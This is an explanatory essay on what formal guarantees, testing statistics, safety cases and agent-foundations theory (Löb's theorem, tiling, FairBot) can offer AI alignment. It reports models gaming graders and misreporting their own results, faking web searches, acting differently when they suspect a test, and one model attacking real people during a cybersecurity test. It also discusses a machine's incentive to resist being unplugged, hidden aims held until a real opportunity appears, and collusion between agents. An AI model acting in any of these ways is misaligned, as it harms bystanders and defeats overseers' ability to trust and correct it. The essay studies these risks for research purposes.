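# Formal guarantees and foundational theory that a future science of AI might provide for alignment

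## What a guarantee about an AI system says

Alignment means that an AI system pursues the aims its makers or users intend, including in situations nobody tested. A guarantee of alignment would be a justified statement that a particular system is aligned, given assumptions that anyone can inspect. No developer can yet offer one for the most capable systems. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with growing autonomy, will always behave as intended, and that recent incidents show they sometimes do not. The paper comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests models before their release. Researchers are trying to supply the missing justification in several ways. Some prove theorems about idealised agents, others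 look for laws of how training shapes a system, and others try to deduce behaviour from a system's internal structure.

The difficulty starts with how developers make these systems. A programmer writes a conventional program line by line, and a reviewer can compare the lines with a design. A neural network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers choose the general shape of the function, the data and a way of scoring the output. An automatic procedure then repeatedly changes the weights in small steps to improve the score. Nobody picks the individual weights, and nobody knows what most of them contribute. Developers therefore have a complete record of the weights but no design to check them against. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* quotes the second International AI Safety Report as saying that the reasons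 for models' behavior are often difficult to predict, "even for developers".

A good training score does not establish how a network will behave outside training either. Two networks can give the same answers to every question in training and still give different answers to a new one. This may be because one learned to pursue what its developers wanted while the other learned to pursue something else that scored equally well.

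### The five parts of a guarantee

A guarantee in the technical sense describes the product itself. A shop guarantee is instead a promise by the maker, for example to replace a kettle if it breaks, and it doesn't change how likely the kettle is to break. An AI company's public commitment to build honest models is a promise of this kind. A technical guarantee has five parts: the system it covers, the property it ascribes to that system, the assumptions it needs, its strength, and the grounds for believing it. The table lists these parts for a steel rod and for an imaginary AI agent that edits a user's files.

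| Part | Steel rod | File-editing agent |
|---|---|---|
| System | A rod 20 mm across, hanging from a fixed beam | One set of weights, with its instructions, tools and permissions |
| Property | Carries its load without stretching permanently | Deletes only the files that the user wants deleted |
| Assumptions | The steel withstands at least 250 newtons per square millimetre; the load hangs straight and still | Tasks in use resemble the test tasks; the testers notice every wrongful deletion |
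| Strength | Holds for every load up to five tonnes | Fewer than 3 failures in 10,000 tasks, with 95% confidence |
| Grounds | Five tonnes weigh about 49,000 newtons; spread over 314 square millimetres, that is 156 newtons on each | 10,000 independent tests without a failure |

Changing any entry changes the guarantee. If the developers retrain the agent or give it access to the user's email, the system is no longer the one they tested.

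The rod's assumptions are easy to check, since a laboratory can pull a sample of the steel until it gives way. The agent's assumptions are the weakest part of its guarantee. The guaranteed property is also far narrower than alignment. An agent that never deletes the wrong file may still overwrite one or send a copy to a stranger. A proof needs a specification, which is a mathematical description of the behaviour or outcomes that count as acceptable, and nobody has one for "pursues the aims its users intend".

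### Kinds of strength

A worst-case guarantee holds for every input in a stated range, as the rod's guarantee does for every load up to five tonnes. Testers cannot establish such a guarantee for a language model by trying inputs one at a time. If a model reads text in fragments from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^500 possible messages of 100 fragments, so the guarantee would require an argument that covers many inputs at once.

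An average-case guarantee holds on average over a stated distribution of inputs, which specifies which inputs occur and how often. A system that fails on one in a million everyday requests could still fail every time on one rare kind of request, and an attacker who finds that kind can send only requests of that kind.

Probabilistic guarantees explicitly allow for chance. The agent's guarantee does so in two ways, which are easy to confuse. The 3 in 10,000 is a limit on how often the agent fails. The 95% describes how reliable the testing method is, since a bad system can pass the tests by luck.

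An asymptotic guarantee holds in the limit of unlimited data, computation or training, and doesn't cover any finite run. Suppose a theorem shows that a learner's error after n examples is at most C divided by the square root of n, for some fixed number C. The error then shrinks towards zero as n grows. If C is 10, the error after a million examples is at most 0.01. If the theorem only establishes that some C exists, nobody can use it to work out whether a million examples are enough or whether the number needed is too large to ever collect.

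Machine-checked proof belongs under grounds. In formal verification, people or programs prove that a system meets its specification, writing the proof in a language precise enough for a small program to check each step. This removes errors in the reasoning but does not test the assumptions. A correct proof about the rod is no help if the supplier delivered weaker steel than the proof assumed. Machine checking also does not strengthen the conclusion, so a machine-checked proof of an asymptotic theorem still guarantees nothing about the system's behavior on any particular day.

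### What 10,000 clean tests establish

Testing is the main source of evidence about today's models, and under good conditions it yields a real, if modest, probabilistic guarantee. Suppose the agent fails on each task with probability p, independently of the other tasks. The chance that it gets through n tasks without failing is (1 − p)^n. To find the limit that 10,000 clean tests support, look for the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

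(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.0003.

If the true rate were higher than 3 in 10,000, a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. This is what "95% confidence" means here, which is different from a 95% probability that the agent is safe. The same calculation gives a limit of roughly 3/n for a clean run of n tests.

A limit of 3 failures in 10,000 uses still allows about 300 in a million. The true number may be zero, but the tests cannot rule out 300. To lower the limit to one in a million, the testers would need about three million tests without a failure. A fault that occurs once in a million uses has only about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 tests. That rate hardly matters if the fault is a misspelt word, but it may be far too high if the fault is an action that does irreversible harm.

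The independence of the tests matters as much as their number. If the 10,000 tests are rewordings of 100 scenarios, and the agent handles every rewording of a scenario alike, the testers have in effect run 100 tests, and the limit rises to about 3 in 100. If a developer fixes a fault that test number 4,000 exposed, the count for the repaired system restarts at zero.

### When use differs from testing

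The calculation puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for tasks like the test tasks. If 1% of real tasks had a feature that no test task had, and the agent failed on every such task, a million uses would include 10,000 of these failures. Running more tests of the same kind would not have revealed the problem.

OpenAI researchers tried to narrow this gap by building tests from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They counted misbehaviour in these replies to forecast its rate after release. Across 60 comparisons, forecast and actual rates were closely correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). But one forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when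 the actual rate was 35.2. It was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

Most of the error came from differences between the simulated software environment and the real one. The users' messages had not changed enough to explain an error of that size. A larger sample would have made the forecast more precise, but it would still have been wrong.

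Testers must also be able to recognise a failure. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) describes reading attempts by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that an automatic grader had marked as cheating. The researcher at first suspected faults in the grader, but on closer inspection found that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

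Unlike the steel rod, AI models can often distinguish a test from real use, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of a model at work and asked whether each came from a test. It classified between 98.9% and 100% of the records from conventional tests as tests, against 5.38% of records from real use. Obvious cues, such as exam-style questions, seem to have driven most of these judgements. It classified only 5.12% of records from the simulated deployment as tests, so more realistic tests can remove many of the cues, at least in ordinary chat.

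More capable models raise, unprompted, the possibility that they are being tested. In December 2026 the British institute AISI published findings from its pre-release testing in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. The same article describes Google's Gemini 4 Argon writing in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

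Calculations based on a test remain valid even if the model is aware of the test, as long as it behaves the same way whatever it believes about its situation. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this property evaluation invariance and criticizes Anthropic for publishing too little to judge whether Mythos 5.2 has it. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states, and in 43% of its audit records they linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. The company gave little indication of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

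Other experiments suggest that the effect can go either way. peralice gave models a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line cut it only from 57% to 53%. These results come from a few days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. If they hold up, tests would make a model like Fable 5.2 look safer than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found the opposite at OpenAI, where all six models studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured shifted the results substantially, with correct and wrong descriptions having opposite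 effects. The findings may be compatible, since peralice's added line also revealed what the benchmark measured.

Models also make the reverse mistake of treating real targets as simulated. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test, by tampering with software that others might install. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A model's belief that it is in a test therefore does not excuse bad behaviour there, because the model can hold the same belief outside a test.

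Tests can be made only so realistic, because testers must withhold from an untrusted system the means of doing serious harm, and useful deployment hands over some of those means. A system with hidden aims could behave well until it met an opportunity that no responsible tester would have created. It would need to recognize only a few real opportunities, not every test. Today's models may not be able to do this reliably, and researchers could try to put an upper limit on how well a model can distinguish real opportunities from tests. But checking that limit requires data from deployment, and the test was supposed to happen before deployment.

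### Safety cases

Since no single piece of evidence is enough, developers have begun to combine many pieces into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. Other safety-critical industries then adopted it. A safety case can include a guarantee as part of its evidence. In a 2024 research plan, AISI expected safety cases for AI to draw on mathematical arguments, experiments, failed attacks by experts, and facts about the company and the people using the system.

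Anthropic has applied this approach to its own models. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides the case that misaligned models will not cause catastrophe into eight claims. One is that unknown, severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely", and another is that, if such misalignment exists, catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One limitation is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. People have to judge an argument in these terms because no program can check it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did so for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked from the report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though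 it removed nothing.

The verdict can also change after new incidents. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. A valid proof stays valid after an incident, although the incident can reveal that one of its assumptions was false.

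Feakins and colleagues make the more basic complaint that AI developers tend to argue a finished model is safe because they could not find anything wrong with it. Engineers, by contrast, trust an aircraft because of decisions they made throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds at its propellers are only one step in the argument. The alignment researcher Ryan Greenblatt has objected to AI safety cases altogether because he thinks developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case involves gathering evidence about risks from the start of development, and they want AI developers to adopt that practice.

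Better habits would help, but aircraft designers also use theories of lift, stress and metal fatigue to predict how a part will behave before anyone builds it. AISI judged in 2024 that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models significantly more advanced than those of the time, because the understanding of AI safety was still too immature.

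## What a theory of agents is expected to deliver

Some researchers hope for a theory that would do for agents (systems that choose actions to pursue goals) what the theory of lift does for aircraft. Their field, agent foundations, studies what agents, goals and good reasoning are, independently of any particular AI system. It tries to formalise ideas such as intelligence and optimisation, which *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) describes as still fairly fuzzy.

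Much of the debate concerns "highly reliable agent designs", a programme from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the programme's question as how to make an agent that keeps pursuing the goals its designers gave it. Standard models of rational choice leave out much of this problem because they place the agent outside its world. A chess program more or less fits such a model, since the board cannot alter the program and the program affects the board only through its moves. An AI system that administers the computers it runs on does not fit, because it is smaller than the world it has to reason about, can change its own parts, and cannot work out every consequence of what it knows. MIRI's researchers looked for principles of good reasoning that would hold under these conditions.

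Supporters gave different accounts of how such principles would make AI safer, and critics sometimes attacked an account that the supporters did not hold. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, sorted the accounts into four cases. Issa Rice had already set out three of them in an online post, *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (riceissa, 2020), and several of the researchers involved commented on it.

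### Four cases for the research

The smallest claim, the incidental-utility case, is that research on agents teaches something useful about AI safety, whether or not other research would teach more. Wei Dai, for example, has argued that decision theory, the study of how to choose well, helps people foresee failures caused by flawed decision procedures in AI systems. But the research may also help developers build more powerful systems sooner, which Dai gave as a reason for no longer working on decision theory.

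According to the deconfusion case, people must replace their muddled concepts of agency before they can hope to align an advanced system. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI compared the current situation to planning a Moon rocket before the invention of calculus. The clearer concepts need not amount to a formal theory. For example, a machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, because it cannot achieve the goal while switched off. People who used to say they could simply unplug a dangerous machine overlooked this, though understanding it takes no equations. MIRI's Rob Bensinger remarked that further progress of this sort is hard to describe in advance.

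In the precise-specification case, the theory must be exact enough to build an agent from the ground up, with a known reason for each part. Yudkowsky once wrote that this would take enough mastery to make a working rationalist "out of toothpicks and rubber bands". Abram Demski, also of MIRI, expects people to manage it eventually.

The prediction case requires a theory that can roughly predict what any agent will do, including a neural network whose workings nobody understands. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who made this case, although some critics seem to have had it in mind. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, openly defends it.

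Apart from incidental utility, each case comes with the claim that this is the most important research in AI safety and that nobody can align smarter-than-human AI without it. Rice and Manheim put the conditions for giving the research top priority into one logical expression:

(AI safety matters) and (work on machine learning systems directly is unlikely to succeed) and [(an imprecise theory helps) or (a precise theory exists and helps) or (a theory that predicts arbitrary agents exists)]

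The "or" inside the square brackets favours the supporters, because a critic who shows that no precise theory of agents exists has still not refuted the deconfusion case. The "and" before the brackets favours the critics, who could win the argument without discussing agents if safety research on ordinary neural networks turned out to be enough. The last condition also looks too generous. A theory might predict every agent and still be too slow to apply, or come too late, so this condition also needs an "and helps". Rice and Manheim allow for this objection in their discussion but leave it out of the expression.

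### One system or every system

People who want to build an agent from the ground up need a theory that lets them understand at least one advanced AI system well enough to predict, to a satisfactory degree, how it will act. People who want to predict whatever system a developer hands them need a theory that does this for every AI system. If P(x) means that people understand system x well enough to make such predictions, the first group needs ∃x P(x) and the second needs ∀x P(x).

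The second demand is much harder, as ordinary software shows. A programmer can write a loop that counts from one to ten and prove that it stops. That proof doesn't help with a stranger's million-line program, which may have no structure that a proof could use. Vanessa Kosoy is a mathematician whose research programme seeks theorems that limit how much reward a learner loses. Kosoy considers the prediction aim too ambitious because analysing arbitrary code is almost always intractable, as Rice's theorem illustrates. In Kosoy's view, the theory would at least need some constraints on how the agent is designed.

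Such constraints allow a middle position, in which a theory might cover every system in some class, such as all networks of one architecture trained by one procedure. Engineering theories usually have this form. The calculation for the steel rod in the previous section holds for every rod of that strength and thickness, but does not cover glass rods. Researchers can also ask for less detail. Demski distinguishes an exact forecast of behaviour from a forecast "in broad strokes", and thinks any theory covering agents in general would have to be much more approximate than a theory for building an agent.

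The building aim avoids arbitrary code, but a theory that makes one system understandable is useful only if somebody builds that system in place of the others. The most capable models of 2026 are neural networks, and their developers did not derive them from any theory of agency. Daniel Dewey, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, raised this objection using the example of AIXI, a mathematically exact ideal agent that needs unlimited computing power. AIXI does not seem to have been applicable to real AI systems, and Dewey thought that further descriptions of this kind might also need too much computing power to be usable. If the well-understood agent needed a thousand times as much computing power as its rivals, most developers would not use it, even though ∃x P(x) would be true.

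### Plans A, B and C

Kosoy answered riceissa's post with a different classification, ordered by the strength of the guarantee that each kind of result would provide.

Plan A consists of a mathematical definition of alignment, a practical algorithm, and a proof that the algorithm satisfies the definition. Kosoy would accept a solid base of theory and evidence in place of a complete proof, as cryptographers do. They often prove that breaking a code would require solving some mathematical problem, then rely on the unproved belief that the problem is hard.

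Plan B uses the same definition but two algorithms. Researchers prove that an impractical algorithm is aligned. They then design a practical one based on it, and argue from experiments and informal reasoning that the practical one is about as well aligned. Kosoy compares the two algorithms to Q-learning and deep Q-learning, two methods by which a program learns from rewards.

In Q-learning, the program keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. The entry estimates the total future reward from taking that action in that state. Suppose the program takes action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. It then corrects the entry:

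Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

α sets the size of the correction, γ makes later rewards count for less, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. If the old entry is 5, the reward 1, the best entry for the new state 10, γ 0.9 and α 0.1, then the new estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and the entry moves a tenth of the way to it, from 5 to 5.5. With finitely many states and actions and bounded rewards, the table converges to the correct values if the program keeps trying every action in every state and reduces α at a suitable rate.

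No computer could hold such a table for a video game in which every possible screen is a state, so deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network that estimates Q(s, a) from the image. The convergence proof for the table does not apply to the network, because correcting the estimate for one screen also changes the estimates for others. In 2020 Kosoy wrote that the method had no known convergence guarantee, and mathematicians have long known of small examples in which Q-learning with approximate values diverges.

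Developers came to trust deep Q-learning anyway, because they could see from the scores that programs trained with it played games well. A failure of alignment may not show up in any test, especially if the system can tell tests from real use, so Plan B would need a stronger reason to believe that the practical algorithm inherits the property. A bound on the difference between the two algorithms' behaviour would provide such a reason, and proving it would bring Plan B close to Plan A.

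Plan C requires rigorous models of all the ways alignment can fail, and informal arguments that a given algorithm avoids them. Kosoy compares this to the theory of overfitting, which occurs when a learner fits its training examples but fails on new ones. One of the theory's concepts, the VC dimension, is the largest number of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way. It is three for straight lines that divide a plane into a "yes" side and a "no" side, because a line can produce any labelling of the corners of a triangle, but no four points allow all sixteen labellings. If a class can fit any labelling of the training examples, fitting the actual labels is no evidence that it will predict new ones correctly. The VC dimension makes the idea of overfitting exact, and helps people reason about it even where they cannot compute the dimension for a real network.

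The hard part of Plan C is covering all failures. An exact model of each known failure would be progress, but a safety argument also needs a reason to think the list of failures is complete, and that reason would have to come from a theory of how AI systems work.

Kosoy matched Plan A roughly with the precise-specification case and, more hesitantly, Plan C with deconfusion. Kosoy thought a sane civilisation would not build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the full range of human abilities, until it could carry out Plan A. In our civilisation, Kosoy thought people should use the best plan that is ready when competing projects become too dangerous to ignore.

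### Momentum or fitness

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, traced much of the disagreement to an attitude he called "realism about rationality". A realist about rationality expects intelligence to resemble momentum, which is mass times velocity and obeys exact laws. Evolutionary fitness is central to biology, but biologists can't write a simple formula for an animal's fitness in terms of its other traits, because fitness depends on the whole organism and its surroundings. Ngo expected intelligence to be more like fitness, because human and animal minds are messy, and so are neural networks, the nearest thing to them so far.

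Kosoy objected that Ngo had confused a general theory with the description of one instance. Physics can describe which shapes continents can take, even though nobody expects a short equation for the coastline of Africa. Similarly, an abstract theory of intelligence would describe possible minds in general, however untidy each one is. Ngo replied that an abstract theory of evolution does not help anyone build a better bird, and that a similarly abstract theory of intelligence might yield only truths such as "agents with more computing power perform better", which are of little use for safety.

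Population genetics suggests that the choice between momentum and fitness is too simple. Biologists have an exact law, the Price equation, for how selection changes a population. When offspring inherit a trait unchanged, the law reads

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / average w

where w is an individual's number of offspring, z is its trait, and Cov(w, z), the covariance, measures how far the two go together. Suppose half of a moth population is dark (z = 1) with three offspring each, and half is light (z = 0) with one each. The average of w is 2 and the covariance is 0.5, so the dark share rises by 0.25, from a half to three quarters. Direct counting gives the same answer. The law is as exact as any in mechanics, but it takes the numbers three and one as given. A biologist has to measure them, or explain them from the details of moths, birds and tree bark.

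A theory of agents may well predict exactly what an agent with certain beliefs and goals will do, but leave open which beliefs and goals a particular trained network has. For alignment, people most need to find out those beliefs and goals.

Demski did not defend the position Ngo had described. Demski doubts that there is a "true rationality" or a true decision theory out in the world, and considers agency more like fitness in biology than momentum in physics. Demski thinks this hardly affects the value of the research, since biologists needed the theory of evolution even though fitness is an untidy concept. Demski argues that making AI safe seems fairly hopeless while people remain so confused about what they mean by agency.

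By 2020 Ngo preferred to frame the dispute as a question of how much the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence reveals about the AI systems people worry about. "Fitness" makes sense for real animals, but "perfect fitness" may not make sense at all, and "perfect rationality" could be equally empty. Ngo was enthusiastic about deconfusion but wanted it to draw more on cognitive science and less on mathematics and logic. Demski replied that agent foundations inherited the perfect reasoner from older decision theory and has been trying to make it more realistic. Logical induction, one of the field's main results, replaces a reasoner who instantly knows every consequence of its beliefs with one that can be computed, though only with an enormous amount of computation.

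The restatement turns a vague argument about whether rationality is "real" into a question that results can help answer. Ngo's doubt gains support if theorems about unlimited reasoners keep failing when computing time is limited, while Demski's approach gains support if the theorems still hold with small corrections.

### How many steps a theory can support

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, accepted that people can learn more about ideal agents but doubted that the knowledge would reach real systems. His argument is about layers of abstraction. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python need not think about how the processor adds numbers, because the result is practically always right. Other programmers can build on that program, and enough layers can produce a search engine. If each layer were only roughly right, its errors would affect the layers above. Similarly, an argument with three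 independent steps, each 80% likely to hold, has only about a 51% chance of holding as a whole.

Shah concluded that an imprecise theory can support things one level above it, as management theory may help someone run a company, but rarely anything further up. MIRI's theories seemed to Shah to be at least two levels from their target, since they would first have to change machine learning, which would then have to produce a safe AGI. The objection does not apply to insights that concern AI safety directly, such as the one about unplugging a machine, because they are only one level away. Shah was more optimistic about Kosoy's plans for the same reason, since all of them refer to the system people will eventually build.

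riceissa turned this reasoning into a definition: a precise theory scales to two or more levels of abstraction or indirection, and an imprecise theory to at most one. David Manheim objected to the definition in the comments. Every added level loses accuracy, Manheim argued, even when the theory underneath is excellent. What distinguishes a good theory is that its users can tell how much they are losing. Economists know that people are not perfectly rational, but they can partly estimate the resulting error, and so they can still build models of whole markets. The later paper that Manheim wrote with Rice nevertheless kept the definition almost unchanged.

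Manheim's version is more useful for guarantees because it is stated in terms of precision, which researchers can measure, whereas the number of levels depends on how one counts them. It also shows how further levels can rest on an imperfect one. A computer works even though single transistors fail, because engineers knew roughly how often to expect failures and allowed for them. A theory of agents could support several further steps if its error bounds were narrow enough to be informative. Shah said that such bounds would be a surprise, and noted that theories of how deep learning generalises did not provide them for its main successes either.

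Demski offered another route to high confidence, borrowed from computer security. Security engineers cannot predict attackers in detail, so they look for an argument that rests on few assumptions, each very likely to be true. Shah answered that the assumptions must then be about the system that is actually built, and that they are hard even to state when the theory is several steps removed from that system. The two agreed that they differed on whether any theory of rationality is precise enough to support a hierarchy of abstractions.

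### Prediction on the model of physics

Wentworth is mainly working towards the prediction aim and expects it to be directly achievable. Wentworth holds that proving this possible would be enough to justify the research, though such a proof isn't necessary. The kind of prediction Wentworth has in mind resembles statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the behaviour of large collections of particles. Quantum mechanics already determines in principle what a litre of air will do, but nobody can do the calculation for some 10^22 molecules. Physicists therefore use a few summary quantities, such as pressure and temperature, and the laws that connect them.

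Developers of neural networks are in a similar position, because they have every weight but cannot tell from the weights what the network is trying to achieve. A theory of Wentworth's kind would identify the few quantities that matter. It would not have to answer every question about every program, so the intractability of arbitrary code does not refute it. Kosoy's objection applies to the literal "for all", and Wentworth can give up exactness and exotic cases while losing little of practical value.

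The pressure of a gas is predictable because it averages over so many molecules that chance fluctuations amount to less than one part in a hundred billion, but an agent's aims may not be an average of anything. An adversary can also search for the rare input that makes a network misbehave, but has no comparable way to make the molecules in a room gather in one corner. A theory of typical behavior might therefore miss the action that matters most for safety.

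### Disagreements about facts and about goals

It is a question of fact whether trained networks have useful summary quantities and whether a theory of limited reasoners can have narrow error bounds. A successful theory would settle these questions, but years without one would show only that the search is hard. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* notes that MIRI itself has moved away from agent foundations after growing pessimistic about getting significant results in the time available. That pessimism is about timing and does not imply that no such theory exists.

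Other disputes are about how much understanding is enough. Even if two people agree about every theorem, one who will accept only a proof wants Plan A, while one who wants to improve the odds of the next system may be content with Plan C. *We are confused about agency*, an essay from 2026, questions the goal of general understanding. It compares agency to life, which has shared principles such as evolution but no single mechanism, and predicts that agents with limited computing power will have no elegant complete theory. It also treats AI safety as an engineering problem, for which it would be enough to learn how a single design can reliably accept correction from another system, or how people could read what it has learned. The essay calls this "deconfusion about a specific agent".

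Ngo had earlier doubted that intelligence has a tidy theory, but took the other side in the comments. In the current theory, a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected value. Ngo took this theory's anomalies as a sign that a much better framework for limited agents remains to be found, just as anomalies in older physics led to relativity. Another commenter argued that a theory of limited agents should become the theory of ideal agents as the limits are removed. The essay's author agreed but pointed out that this constrains a clean theory without showing that one exists.

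Narrowing the goal also depends on the part of a system that engineers understand persisting, which nobody has established. One critic of the essay argued that a system able to modify itself may discard that part. To know which parts will last, the engineers would need to understand minds in general, so the modest aim would require the ambitious one. A design that provably preserved the relevant part would answer the critic without a general theory, and would be an instance of ∃x P(x).

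## Theorems about ideal reasoners and learners

A system that designs its own successor, like one that modifies itself, may discard whatever made it safe. Some of the earliest theorems in agent foundations therefore concern what grounds a reasoner could have for trusting its next version. Later theorems concern how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims one has not yet worked out, and how much a learner must lose before it knows its environment.

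### Trusting a successor

Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving that the action is safe, using a fixed formal system such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers. The agent is considering building a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. It cannot check the successor's future actions one by one, because a successor would be of little use if the agent could foresee everything it would do. The agent instead needs a general argument that the successor will do only what it has proved safe, and that whatever the successor has proved is true.

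The second half of that argument runs into a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □φ for the statement that a proof of φ exists, which arithmetic can express about itself, and ⊢ for "proves". Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the theorem in this form:

if PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ

PA can prove "if PA proves φ, then φ" (written □φ → φ) only when it already proves φ. This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. If PA proves □φ → φ, then adding "not φ" to its axioms gives an enlarged system that proves PA has no proof of φ. The enlarged system thereby proves its own consistency, because adding "not φ" leads to a contradiction only if PA proves φ. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system must then be inconsistent, so PA proves φ.

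Let Safe(b) stand for "action b is safe". The agent knows that its successor will do b only if □Safe(b) holds. To approve the successor, it needs □Safe(b) → Safe(b) for every b the successor might choose. If the shared system proved this for all actions, then by Löb's theorem it would prove every action safe, including disastrous ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in 2013. The obstacle does not show that the successor is dangerous. A person who trusts PA may be right to trust both the agent and its successor, but the agent cannot reach that conclusion by its own rule.

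One partial solution is to give the original agent a stronger system than its successor. An agent that uses PA plus an axiom that PA's proofs are sound can approve a successor that uses plain PA, but that successor cannot approve another like itself. An agent that starts with ten such axioms, each added on top of the last, can have a line of ten approved successors, each reasoning in a weaker system than the one before.

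Another way around the obstacle is to replace proof with probability. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, but he did not show that such agents trust their successors. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch some proofs that they do. They say a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them later. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which roughly means doing what one would have wanted to commit to beforehand.

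The simplest of their theorems covers an agent that chooses its whole policy, a complete list of responses to everything it might observe, in a single calculation. They assume that only outward behaviour affects how well the agent fares. Every policy that involves self-modification then has a counterpart that behaves the same way without it and does equally well, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof is short because the agent makes all its decisions in advance, which avoids the hard problem of trusting a later self to make them.

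An agent that chooses one response at a time does face that problem, and it can get stuck with a worse outcome. Suppose someone asks it twice to press a red or a green button, and erases its memory of the first choice in between. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability q to pressing red the other time, red is worth 5q and green 10(1 − q), so red looks better whenever q is above two thirds. Such an agent has a good reason to rewrite itself. The theorem for this kind of agent assumes that such failures do not arise, and it allows each self-modification to change only one response. It also requires the agent to know how good its best later action will be before it knows which action that is. Demski and colleagues count this requirement as a weakness and compare it to knowing the quality of your next chess move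 before finding it.

These theorems do not rule out self-modification when an agent is indifferent to it. They apply equally to agents with good and bad aims, so they could help preserve a safe design but cannot produce one. Applying them to a trained network would require showing that the network chooses roughly by maximising expected utility, and that its possible self-modifications fall within the theorems' limits. Nobody has shown this for any network, and Demski and colleagues say that theorems about tiling are a long way from giving significant practical advice.

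### Cooperation between programs

Löb's theorem also has a constructive use. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. Let φ be "both FairBots cooperate". PA can verify that if φ has a proof, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, and will therefore cooperate itself. So PA proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA also proves φ, and both cooperate. As long as PA proves only truths about the programs involved, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

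This FairBot searches through proofs of any length. Andrew Critch designed a version that searches only proofs of up to k symbols. Analyzing it requires a bounded form of Löb's theorem, which *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) also uses. Suppose the system can prove that, for all k above some threshold, if φ[k] has a proof within the limit k, then φ[k] is true. Then φ[k] has such a proof for every k above a second threshold. No one yet knows how large the second threshold must be. Levine writes that a good explicit bound would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues have checked proofs of such cooperation by machine.

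This result has both benefits and risks for alignment, because AI agents that can inspect one another could also collude against the people they work for. Extending it to trained networks would require short proofs, starting from a network's weights, about what the network will do. FairBot is a few lines of code with an obvious logical structure, which trained networks lack. Levine's first proposed computation uses two small, explicitly written agents and a weak proof system, so the work does not yet cover networks.

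### Prices for unproved claims

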